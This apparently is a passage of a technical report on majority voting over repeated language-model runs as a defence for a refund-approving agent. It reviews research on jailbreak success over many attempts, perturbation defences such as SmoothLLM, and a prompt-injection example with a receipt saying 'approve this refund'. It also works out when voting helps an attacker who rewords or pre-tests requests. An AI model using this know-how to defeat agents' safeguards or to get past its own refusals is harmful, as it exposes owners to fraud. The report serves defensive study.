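### How attack success grows over many attempts

The same mixture of easy and hard requests determines how fast an attacker's success grows with the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this growth for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. The paper is by a different group from the one that studied voting.

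Their model gives each harmful request its own probability of success per attempt, θ, and assumes that θ follows a Beta(α, β) distribution across requests. The number of successes in a fixed number of attempts then follows a beta-binomial distribution. The chance that all m attempts on a randomly chosen request fail is

E[(1 − θ)^m] = Γ(α + β)Γ(β + m) / (Γ(β)Γ(α + β + m))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. For large m this is close to a constant times m^(−α). The chance of failing on any one request falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over requests falls as a power law, because a few requests are very hard to break.

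For Beta(1,9), the formula simplifies to 9/(9 + m). This is the chance that a customer who picks one wording at random and never changes it fails all m attempts against an agent that does not vote. For 44 attempts the chance is 17 percent, compared with 1 percent if every wording had q = 0.1, because the customer may pick a wording that rarely works and then keep using it.

Voting makes repeating the same wording much less effective. When q is small, the chance that a k-vote majority goes the attacker's way is roughly proportional to q^((k + 1)/2), so the exponent α in the power law becomes 2α/(k + 1). A customer who repeats one randomly chosen wording 1,000 times fails every time in about 14 percent of cases with three votes and about 32 percent with five, compared with less than 1 percent without voting. A customer who uses a new wording for each of the 1,000 attempts is almost certain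 to succeed at least once, even against five votes.

To test their model, Feng, Liu and colleagues ran three automated attack methods against two target models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, and had two automated judges score the results. For each of the twelve combinations of attack, target and judge, they made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests to estimate the true success rates accurately. They then used only 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests an attacker would break within 1,000 attempts.

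The beta-binomial method's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler baseline that takes each request's observed success rate at face value. The baseline fails on requests that never broke in the 100 attempts because it assigns them no chance of ever breaking. A request that breaks once in 500 attempts on average will usually show no success in 100 but will probably break within 1,000. In one combination, the true figure was 92.6 percent, while the baseline predicted 77.2 percent and the beta-binomial method predicted 89.4 percent.

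A single try is also a poor guide to which attack is more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

The Beta distribution passed the researchers' tests of fit in nine of the twelve combinations. Some of the poor fits had unusually many requests that almost always or almost never broke. The remaining errors tended to be underestimates, which are more dangerous for an owner than overestimates. The tests did not include the most capable models of the time, and none of the targets used a vote.

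The fitted distributions give a rough idea of how much a vote could achieve. For a Beta distribution, the variation between requests makes up 1/(α + β + 1) of the variance of a single try. This share ranges from about 6 percent to about 60 percent across the twelve published fits. It is 9 percent in the refund example, towards the mild end of the range. However, these fits compare different harmful requests, not rewordings of one request. The attackers could also draw a new wording for each attempt, so some of the variation counted here as within a request comes from wording, and a vote on one wording could not remove it.

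### Voting over altered copies

The vote can average over some of the differences between wordings if the owner has the agent reword the request. The agent makes k altered copies, runs the model once on each and counts the results, instead of running the model k times on the same text. The relevant probability is then the average of q over the altered copies, not the q of the attacker's exact text.

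Suppose a customer has found a strange wording that gets a claim approved in 98 percent of the agent's runs, but slightly altered versions succeed only 10 percent of the time. A majority vote over eleven runs of the original wording would approve the claim almost every time, while a vote over eleven altered versions would approve it with probability 0.0003. If the altered versions succeeded 60 percent of the time, that probability would rise to 0.75.

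*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of vote as a defence against jailbreaks. The method randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each copy of the request. A judging program classifies each of the model's responses as harmful or harmless, and the system returns a response from the majority side. The idea comes from randomised smoothing, an earlier defence for image classifiers that adds random noise to copies of an image and takes a vote.

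Tests against attacks measured the defence's resistance directly. One attack adds a string of odd characters to a harmful request. It succeeded 98 percent of the time on the model Vicuna and 51 percent on Llama 2. When the defence randomly swapped characters in more than six copies of the request, the attack's success fell below 1 percent on both models, because the strings depended on their exact characters and small changes broke them. Even two copies reduced success on Vicuna to 13.9 percent. A version of the attack designed with the defence in mind did no better than the ordinary one.

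The defence was less reliable against an attack that relies on the meaning of the text. It cut that attack's success by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. Changing a few letters leaves a persuasive story intact, so a customer who invents a sympathetic reason for a refund would probably be almost as persuasive if the agent misspelled some of the words.

Altering the text also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5 percent of the characters and voting over 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7 to 70.3 percent.

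Robey and colleagues also gave a mathematical guarantee that assumes an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it rarely holds. Attack success fell quickly with the first few changed characters and then levelled off above zero. With random swaps, their fitted curve for the character-string attack on Llama 2 levels off at 1.3 percent. The meaning-based attack generally declined more slowly and levelled off higher. They replaced the assumption with one that allows a small share of altered copies to succeed, and calculated the defence's success from a binomial tail.

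How much voting helps against the remaining 1.3 percent average success rate depends on how the successes are spread across requests. If every harmful request succeeds in 1.3 percent of its altered copies, eleven votes reduce the attacker's chance to about 1 in 500 million. If 1.3 percent of requests succeed in nearly all of their altered copies, voting does nothing to stop them, and an attacker who can search will look for those requests. Telling the two cases apart requires repeated measurements on each request, because the average is the same in both.

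Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, state a condition that applies to any vote over altered copies. The vote refuses a harmful request with probability at least 1 − ε if the model refuses each of the N copies with probability of at least

½ + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N))

To keep the risk to 1 percent, the model would have to refuse 98 percent of the altered copies when there are 10, but only 65 percent when there are 100. For small votes, this condition is stricter than necessary. With 11 copies it requires 96 percent, while an exact binomial calculation requires only about 81 percent. The required share never drops below one half, so adding copies can't protect a request whose altered versions mostly succeed. The paper's own method first scrambles each copy and then repairs it, for example by paraphrasing or correcting the spelling,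 so that the model reads normal text.

Other defences rewrite the whole request while trying to keep its meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposed this because changing characters harms performance on ordinary requests too much. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), voting over such rewrites held the success rate of one type of attack to 2–3 percent, but attacks based on formal logic succeeded 30–49 percent of the time. A rewrite that keeps the meaning of a request may also keep whatever made the model comply.

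### Tests against an attacker who keeps trying

The closest test of an ordinary vote against an attacker concerns prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. For example, a customer could attach a receipt that contains the text "approve this refund". *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested plain self-consistency, among other defences, against such attacks and found that it gave only limited protection. The planted text often made most of the samples follow the attacker, so the vote produced the answer the attacker wanted. In one example, four of the five sampled answers were what the attacker wanted.

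Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors that are correlated across samples, but independent samples can produce the same result. Once the planted text is part of the request, q may be 0.8, and a majority of five independent votes then goes to the attacker 94 percent of the time.

SecInfer is a defence that varies the owner's instructions to the model from one sample to the next, then selects the answer that best fits the owner's task. When the task has a fixed list of possible answers, it discards any answer not on the list before counting the rest. The SecInfer paper reports that the defence worked well against seven existing attacks and six designed specifically to defeat it.

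These experiments measure how often a prepared input gets past a defence, not how many attempts an attacker needs when he can see each result and try again. In Robey and colleagues' adaptive test, the attacker prepared the character strings on a stand-in for the defended system, then used them on the system itself. A limited search found no experiment on this report's central case, in which an attacker repeats or rewords a request until a voting agent complies.

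An owner could start by measuring q for many wordings of the same bad claim. A small sample could easily miss the wordings that matter, which are those with q above one half. If one wording in 512 is like this, the owner would need to test about 1,500 randomly chosen wordings to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

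## Do a model's repeated answers behave like independent votes?

Repeated answers to one fixed request are very nearly independent if the agent starts every run afresh. They become dependent when the runs share something that varies by chance, such as an opening stretch of reasoning. Answers also look correlated when a researcher pools many requests, but that correlation comes from differences between the requests and does not weaken a vote on any one of them. These findings come from measurements of accuracy and agreement, none of which involved an attacker.

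### How much current models vary

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The strictest score estimates how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of a family's four questions four times. A single wrong answer lowers this score sharply, because if a model gets a question right in five of its six runs, the chance that four runs picked from those six are all right is only one in three.

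The top five models get 96 to 98 percent of single tries right, but on average they would get all 16 runs right for only 85.8 percent of families.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 runs | All 16, if every run were equally likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
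| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |

The last column is the one-try score raised to the sixteenth power. The measured scores are far higher, so the failures must cluster on particular questions. A model gets most questions right every time and fails a few repeatedly.

Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict score comes from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest comes from questions it got right in some runs and wrong in others. Voting could reduce failures on the mixed questions where the right answer is the most common one, but it can't help with questions the model always gets wrong.

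Results also differ between near-identical questions. Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85 percent of the four-question families with any failure had failures on only one question, and the model got the other three right in every run. A customer who rewords a refund request would exploit this unevenness, although some of the variants in the test change the right answer as well as the wording.

The scores understate how reliable models are on everyday requests, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model on a test panel had failed. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished collecting questions, so the selection did not target those models directly. Longer reasoning made answers more consistent. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score rose from 63.1 percent at low reasoning effort to 80.5 percent at high effort.

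### What independence means for a fixed request

Two answers to the same request are independent if seeing one doesn't help you predict the other once you know how often the agent gives each answer. If the refund agent approves a bad claim in 10 percent of runs and its answers are independent, the chance that it approves the claim on the next run is 10 percent, whatever it did on the last one. Answers can be independent even when they are almost always the same, as with an agent that approves a claim in 99 percent of runs.

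Pooling requests makes independent answers look correlated. Suppose an owner picks one of the customer's wordings at random and runs the agent on it twice, with q following the Beta(1,9) distribution used above for rewording. The first run approves with probability 10 percent. If it does, the chance that the second run also approves rises to 18 percent (the average of q² divided by the average of q, or 1/55 divided by 1/10). The runs don't affect each other. The chance rises because a wording that was approved once is probably one the agent approves more often than average.

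The correlation between two answers to a randomly chosen request is

r = Var(q) / (q̄(1 − q̄))

where q̄ is the average of q over all requests. In this example r is 0.09, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between wordings.

Pooled correlations are often large. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, ran Claude Haiku 4.5 thirty times on each of several hundred mathematics problems. They used the first ten runs to find the model's most common answer to each problem, then checked whether the other twenty runs agreed with it. The pooled correlation was 0.44 on grade-school problems and 0.48 on problems from AIME, a hard competition for school students. When they grouped the AIME problems by how much the first ten runs agreed, the correlation within each group fell to between 0.04 and 0.14. This drop is what we would expect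 if most of the pooled correlation came from differences between problems.

Eleven fresh runs on the customer's exact message count as eleven independent votes, whatever q is. A correlation pooled across different requests does not reduce that number. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which describes a system for a mathematics competition, argues that a model makes the same systematic mistakes whatever the random seed, so eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as only 2.6 independent votes. On a fixed request, however, systematic mistakes appear as a high q, as with the planted text in the receipt, and do not make the answers depend on each other.

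### A measurement within single requests

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) tested whether a model's repeated answers are independent, using a public record of answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small older model. The record has 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from each of five separate sessions, all at a temperature of 0.8.

If the answers within a session depended on each other, the success rate on a given problem would vary between sessions more than expected by chance. For a problem that the model solves in 27 percent of runs, about its average, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points between sessions of 256 answers. Bay and Yearick subtracted this chance variation and found a correlation within a problem of about 0.0007, with a 95 percent interval from 0.0005 to 0.0009. That correlation would raise the standard deviation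 only from 2.8 to 3.0 points. When they pooled the problems, the correlation in the same data was 0.40.

For the refund agent, a correlation of 0.0007 would make an eleven-vote majority about 8 percent more likely to be wrong, but the probability would still round to 0.0003. The result supports the binomial calculations for fresh runs on a fixed request, although it comes from one small model on mathematics problems.

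### The effective number of votes

When answers do depend on each other, k votes carry less information than k independent votes would. Each vote has variance q(1 − q), and each pair of votes with correlation r has covariance r × q(1 − q). Adding these up and dividing by k² gives the variance of the share of approvals:

(q(1 − q)/k) × (1 + (k − 1)r)

Independent votes would have the same variance if there were only

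k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

of them. This is the effective number of votes. The formula comes from survey research, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers. With eleven votes and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 11/(1 + 10 × 0.1), or 5.5. However many votes the agent takes, the effective number never exceeds 1/r.

| Correlation (r) | 11 votes are worth | 101 votes are worth | Upper limit |
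|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0007 | 10.9 | 94 | about 1,400 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

An owner can estimate r by running the agent on the same request in batches, ideally on different days. Suppose each batch has 50 runs and q is 0.1. If the runs are independent, the number of approvals per batch should average 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.1. A standard deviation of 4.2 would mean the variance is four times as large. Correlation between runs multiplies the variance by 1 + 49r, so r would be about 0.06.

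The effective number describes how precisely a vote measures the share of approvals, but using it to calculate the chance of a wrong majority can give a figure that is far too low. Suppose the agent draws one opening stretch of reasoning at random and continues all its votes from there, and that the chance of approval after a given opening follows the Beta(1,9) distribution. Then r is 0.09, and 101 votes measure the share about as precisely as ten independent votes. Eleven independent votes at q = 0.1 would produce a wrong majority with probability 0.0003, but these 101 votes produce one with probability 0.0027, about nine times as high.

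The tail is the same as for a customer who rewords the request at random, but here the customer can paste in the same message each time, because the agent samples a new opening on every try.

### Where independence breaks down

Some systems save computing by branching several answers from one partly finished chain of reasoning. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how similar such branches are. They asked two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, to reason about cases from kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and social-science experiments. For each case they sampled several stretches of reasoning, then drew several probability estimates from each stretch. Shared reasoning typically explained about half of the variance between estimates for the same case, which means that estimates from the same stretch had a correlation of about 0.5.

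If votes behaved the same way, eleven branches from one opening would be worth fewer than two independent votes. This figure is only a rough guide, because Smolin and Wilder measured numerical estimates rather than votes, on 30 cases in each of the three areas. The correlation should also depend on where the branches separate, since answers that share a long opening have less room to differ. As Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe explain, adding branches gives a more precise estimate of what the model concludes from the opening it happened to draw, which may differ from what it would usually conclude.

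Branching can still provide useful information if the agent starts from several separate chains. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut chains short and had the model finish them again. Correct answers reappeared more often than wrong ones, so they gave more weight to answers that reappeared. Their experiments measured accuracy on mathematics and science questions.

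Repeated readings of the current answer from a single unfinished chain are even weaker evidence. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, checked a small reasoning model's answer every 64 tokens in 1,500 chains of reasoning on mathematics problems. In nearly all of them, three readings in a row agreed at some point. The first answer they agreed on was right 50.5 percent of the time, while the finished chains were right 90.7 percent of the time. On one problem the model gave the same wrong answer ten times in a row before reaching the right one. Each reading covers most of the same reasoning as the one before, so ten matching readings show only that a single line of reasoning has not yet led to a different answer.

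Shared retrieved material could have a similar effect. Suppose the refund agent searches the shop's policies once, and all eleven runs read the passages it finds. The search may occasionally miss the rule that excludes the claim, and then all eleven runs lack it. This fits Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe's mathematical model, in which all the votes share one randomly drawn state, but they did not measure this effect. Searching separately in each run would remove the dependence. If the search always returns the same passages, they are part of the request, and the votes stay independent.

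### Panels of different models

Asking several different models does not guarantee independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Over 1,000 items, the mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member 71.8 percent. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94 percent of the time.

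*SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel of 21 judges to check product labels for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Together, the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel clearly outperformed every individual member, unlike Kohli's panel.

Both studies pool many items, so their correlations can't be compared with the correlation of 0.0007 that Bay and Yearick found within single problems. The two studies show that an item that misleads one model often misleads others. In one family of spatial puzzles in Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

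Even so, a panel of different models can correct some errors that repeated samples from one model cannot. If one model's most likely response to the customer's message is to wrongly approve, the other models may outvote it, provided that they do not share the same wrong answer.

### Agents that take many steps

An agent that takes many steps can complete several whole runs and vote on the outcomes, or it can vote on each step before taking the next.

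Whole runs are independent only if no run can affect another. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, met this condition by making a separate call for each run and giving the agents tools that could only read a fixed collection of documents. Agents built on four models each answered 200 questions ten times. A vote over three runs raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points. Mehta attributes the small gain to early wrong actions that commit a run to a wrong path, and to some questions on which most runs go wrong in the same way. On those questions, the wrong answer was the most likely one even though the runs were independent.

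Mehta notes that a shared database would break independence if earlier runs could modify it. Suppose one of the refund agent's runs adds a note to the customer's file saying that the claim looks valid. Every later run would read the note. To prevent this, the owner could give each run its own copy of the file or make the file read-only.

A vote on whole runs also needs outcomes that a program can compare. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that voting does not work for long reports or for tasks with several answers. In coding tasks, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) runs each program against a set of tests and votes on whether it passes. That is useful for research, but a deployed agent often has no tests that define the right result. The refund agent's runs can be compared without tests because each one ends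 in approval or refusal.

Voting on each step can be much more effective than voting on the final answer because it corrects mistakes before they accumulate. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 5 percent chance of error, and any error spoils the result. A single run succeeds 60 percent of the time. If the agent completes eleven runs and all the failed ones give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, a majority vote is right 75 percent of the time. If the agent takes eleven votes on each step, it gets all ten steps right 99.99 percent of the time. Both methods use 110 model calls. This calculation assumes the votes on each step are independent.

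Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used step-by-step voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. Their system made more than a million moves without an error. For each move, it sampled proposals until one was ahead of every other by a fixed number of votes, d. If each proposal is right with probability p and all the wrong proposals agree, the vote is right with probability

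1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

With p = 0.99, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34 percent chance of completing the 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks without an error, and requiring a lead of four gives a 99 percent chance. Voting on whole runs would not work here, because practically no run would be free of errors.

Each model call in this system received only the information it needed for its move. The system also discarded responses with warning signs such as faulty formatting, because such signs might indicate errors that several votes share. The method needs steps small enough that the right move is more likely than any wrong one, and the researchers specified the steps in advance.

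Limiting the context for each call matters because all the votes on a step normally share the same history. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model makes more mistakes when its own earlier mistakes remain in its context. In tests on Gemma 3 12B, showing the model fewer of its recent turns improved performance considerably, while majority voting hardly helped. The votes may be independent given a fixed history, but mistakes in that history make every vote more likely to be wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises these findings, reports that larger models have the same problem, but that it disappears when a model reasons before it answers.

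The refund agent could vote separately on finding the order, checking the return date and applying the policy, and pass only the agreed facts from one step to the next. A wrong fact that won an early vote would still affect every later step. If an error at any of ten steps could lead to a payout, the customer's chance of a wrongful payout per attempt could be up to about ten times the chance that a single step's vote goes wrong, so the agent would need a few more votes per step to keep the same overall risk.

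## When does voting help the attacker?

Voting helps the attacker whenever the answer he wants is already the most likely one. If a wording gets a bad claim approved in 60 percent of the refund agent's runs, a majority vote over eleven runs raises the customer's calculated chance of approval to 75 percent, and a vote over 101 runs raises it to 98 percent. Researchers have measured how often the most common answer is wrong, mostly on hard exam questions, but not every wrong answer is useful to an attacker.

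A vote can backfire in two other ways. A minority answer can win if the agent counts different wordings of the same answer separately. Voting also makes the agent predictable on tasks where it should act at random.

### How votes strengthen the leading answer

The binomial formula used earlier for small values of q also works for large ones:

| Votes (k) | q = 0.55 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
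| 1 | 55% | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 57% | 65% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 68% | 94% |
| 11 | 63% | 75% | 99% |
| 21 | 68% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 101 | 84% | 98% | over 99.99% |

Voting suppresses the minority answer, which here is the refusal. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, call plurality voting a "mode amplifier" and prove one bound for when the right answer leads and another for when a wrong answer leads. In the second case, the earlier bound for rival answers applies to the right answer, whose chance of winning shrinks exponentially with the number of votes. Each extra vote lowers the upper bound on the chance that the vote ends in refusal by about 2 percent at q = 0.6, and by 20 percent at q = 0.8.

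A customer who can retry freely gains little from the vote. At q = 0.6 he needs 1.7 attempts on average when the agent takes one sample and 1.3 when it takes a vote over eleven. He gains much more if the wording has to work the first time, for example because the shop accepts only one claim per order. The vote also helps people he shares the wording with. If five people each submit it once, the chance that all five get a refund is 8 percent with one sample and about 90 percent with a vote over 101.

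If the attacker has access to the same model, he can privately test each wording 50 times and submit only one that succeeds in most of those runs. The shop would then see a single successful claim with no refusals before it. His estimates of how often each wording succeeds would be rough if he didn't know the agent's instructions or what it reads from the order database.

Requiring a larger majority makes the attacker's search harder. If the agent pays only when 8 of 11 runs approve, a wording with q = 0.6 succeeds 30 percent of the time, half its chance against a single sample. With many votes and the same required share, only wordings with q above 8/11, or about 73 percent, keep working. Under the refund agent's Beta(1,9) distribution, about one wording in 120,000 exceeds that threshold, compared with one in 512 for a simple majority. The stricter rule also makes the agent reject more honest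 claims.

### How often the leading answer is wrong

The measurements in this part all concern accuracy on questions with known answers, and none involved an attacker.

Li and Long drew nine answers from each of two models on every problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. A wrong answer got the most votes on 28.4 percent of problems for gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. In most of these cases, the right answer never appeared among the nine. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6 percent of all problems. Li and Long cut each answer off at 1,024 tokens, which may have raised the error rates by leaving some solutions unfinished.

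Drawing more samples makes a right answer more likely to appear, but the vote eventually stops improving. In the Llama-3.2-1B test described earlier, Bay and Yearick found at least one right answer among 256 samples on 88 percent of problems, while the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45 percent after about 64 samples. On the 43 percent of problems that make up the difference, the model could produce the right answer but the vote didn't choose it. Bay and Yearick also analysed up to 10,000 answers per problem on grade-school mathematics, where two Llama 3 models each found a right answer to practically every problem. The vote was right on 87 percent of problems for the model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 97 percent for the one with 70 billion, so the gap was much smaller for the stronger model.

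*When Self-Consistency Backfires* compares majority voting with a single sample, question by question. Two small models answered each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, at least 64 times. A majority vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6 percent of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B.

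Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama. This is possible because voting can raise accuracy on one question by more than it can lower it on another. If the right answer trails, a single sample is right less than half the time, so voting can lower accuracy by at most 50 percentage points. If the right answer leads narrowly among four options, a single sample may be right only slightly more than a quarter of the time, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. The largest measured loss was 47 points and the largest gain was 70. Llama's result is weaker evidence than Qwen's because Llama's single answers were barely better than guessing.

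A larger model's most common answer can also be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs by 53 graduate students who wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers per question. On 28 percent of the GPQA-Diamond questions, every student who tested gpt-4.1 found that at least 80 percent of the samples agreed on one answer and no more than 30 percent were right. This suggests that the mistakes did not depend on one particular prompt, although most questions had only a few testers.

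The table compares how often the vote was wrong in these four studies. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models.

| Model | Parameters | Released | Test | Samples per question | Vote wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | September 2024 | MATH-500 | 256 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | September 2024 | MATH-500 | 9 | 27% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | unpublished | April 2025 | MATH-500 | 9 | 28% |
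| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | April 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | 64 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | September 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | 64 | 63% |
| gpt-4.1 | unpublished | April 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | 50 | 52% |

These models are all well over a year old, and the tests are deliberately hard, so the most common answer should be wrong less often when a current model handles routine claims. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested two newer models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on finance questions. They also asked each question in altered forms, including paraphrases, translations and versions with reordered options. The models were right 91 percent of the time. Sixty percent of their mistakes came with high agreement between versions, and in 78 percent of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

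This experiment changed the wording instead of resampling answers to the same wording, so it is closer to a vote over altered copies than to an ordinary vote. Voting over altered copies would not fix a mistake that the model makes on every copy. Adding a second model might not fix it either. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on the same 159 items, while independent errors would have produced only about 45 shared mistakes of any kind.

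If a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, making its votes more independent would not change that. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated independent votes from each question's usual mix of answers, which they estimated from separate runs. For five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement on wrong answers. For the GPT-4.1 models in Ding's data, it reproduced 81 to 93 percent on GPQA-Diamond but only 59 to 78 percent on competition mathematics. The rest could be due to differences between the runs, which came from different students.

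Voting can lower the score on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong. These losses usually don't show in the average, but *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports a case where the average fell. On questions about what is happening in a video, a single call to a Gemini model scored 78.5 and a vote over three runs scored 77.4. The runs tended to misread the video in the same way, such as by counting one person twice when the camera shot changed.

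### Why agreement is a poor warning

Many wrong answers win the vote by a wide margin, so an owner who checks only for close votes will miss them. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, when at least three quarters of the samples agreed, the leading answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time for Qwen and 28.6 percent for Llama. In Ding's data, gpt-4.1 answers with at least 80 percent agreement on GPQA-Diamond were wrong 48 percent of the time.

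Agreement was more useful in the finance study, where low-agreement answers had about eight times the odds of being wrong. Keeping only the high-agreement answers lowered the error rate by about a third. Most of the mistakes remained, because each model's samples agreed on about nine items in ten.

Giving more weight to confident answers does not seem to help either. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five tests, 280 combinations in all. None beat a plain vote by a statistically significant amount after correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain one 98.5 percent of the time.

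Agreement therefore cannot replace the tests suggested earlier, in which the owner measures q for many wordings of a bad claim. The owner should repeat those tests when the model changes. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether models can apply rules with nested exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on one set of rules rose from 89.7 to 98.5 percent between March and April, although the model's name stayed the same. An update could remove a wrong mode or create one.

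A benchmark's error rate can overstate the risk, because some wrong answers are of no use to an attacker. In the same test, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both judged an eligible person ineligible in all three of their runs. A vote would probably have confirmed the mistake, but an outsider who keeps retrying would gain nothing from it, because it harms the applicant. The error rate can also understate the risk, because the benchmark's questions were not written by someone looking for profitable mistakes. An attacker chooses his own wording and can add misleading material, such as the receipt with planted instructions described earlier.

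### Does reasoning make wrong answers coincide?

A vote can discard mistakes more easily when they differ from each other. In the main experiment, Althoubi tested whether reasoning before answering makes a model repeat the same mistake. Comparisons between reasoning models and other models are hard to interpret because the models usually also differ in training and size. Althoubi used Qwen3, which lets a developer switch reasoning on or off without changing the model. The experiment used two versions from 2025, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and drew eight answers per problem on five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

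The measure is the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers picked at random from the same problem are identical. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose six of the eight samples are wrong, with four giving 12 and two giving 15. The index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or 0.47. It would be 1 if all six gave the same answer and 0 if no two did.

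With reasoning on, the index rose in all ten combinations of model and test, by a median of 0.13. For the larger model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49, and the number of distinct answers fell from 542 to 334. Reasoning also makes the model right more often, so the two modes get different problems wrong. Althoubi controlled for this by comparing only problems that each mode got wrong at least twice. The index still rose in all nine combinations with enough problems to compare. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, so the evidence is mainly their consistent direction.

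Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 36.9 percent to 13.6 percent on average. Voting found the right answer on 14.4 percent of these problems without reasoning and 9.8 percent with it, though that difference may be due to chance. The two effects roughly cancelled, so across all eight models in the study, a vote of eight samples removed about a quarter of the single-sample mistakes on MATH-500, with or without reasoning.

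An agent that can only approve or refuse has only one way to be wrong about a given claim, so its collision index is already 1 and reasoning cannot raise it. If the results carry over to such decisions, reasoning should help the owner by reducing how often the agent's most common answer is wrong. The concentration of errors matters more for an agent that chooses an amount of money or writes a free-text answer. For both kinds of agent, reducing ordinary mistakes doesn't guarantee that an attacker will provoke fewer.

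### When good answers split the vote

A bad answer can win the vote without being more likely than all the good answers combined. In an example from *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026), a system draws nine answers from a stored set of 20 that contains eight right answers, then takes the most common. The vote is right 20.5 percent of the time if the 12 wrong answers are identical and 97.8 percent of the time if they all differ.

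Self-consistency normally benefits from this effect. In Bay and Yearick's data, the right answer had more than half of the samples on only 20 percent of problems, yet the vote was right on 45 percent because the mistakes were scattered. But the same effect can also help an attacker. If the eight identical answers are bad and the 12 good answers are all worded differently, the bad answer wins 97.8 percent of the time.

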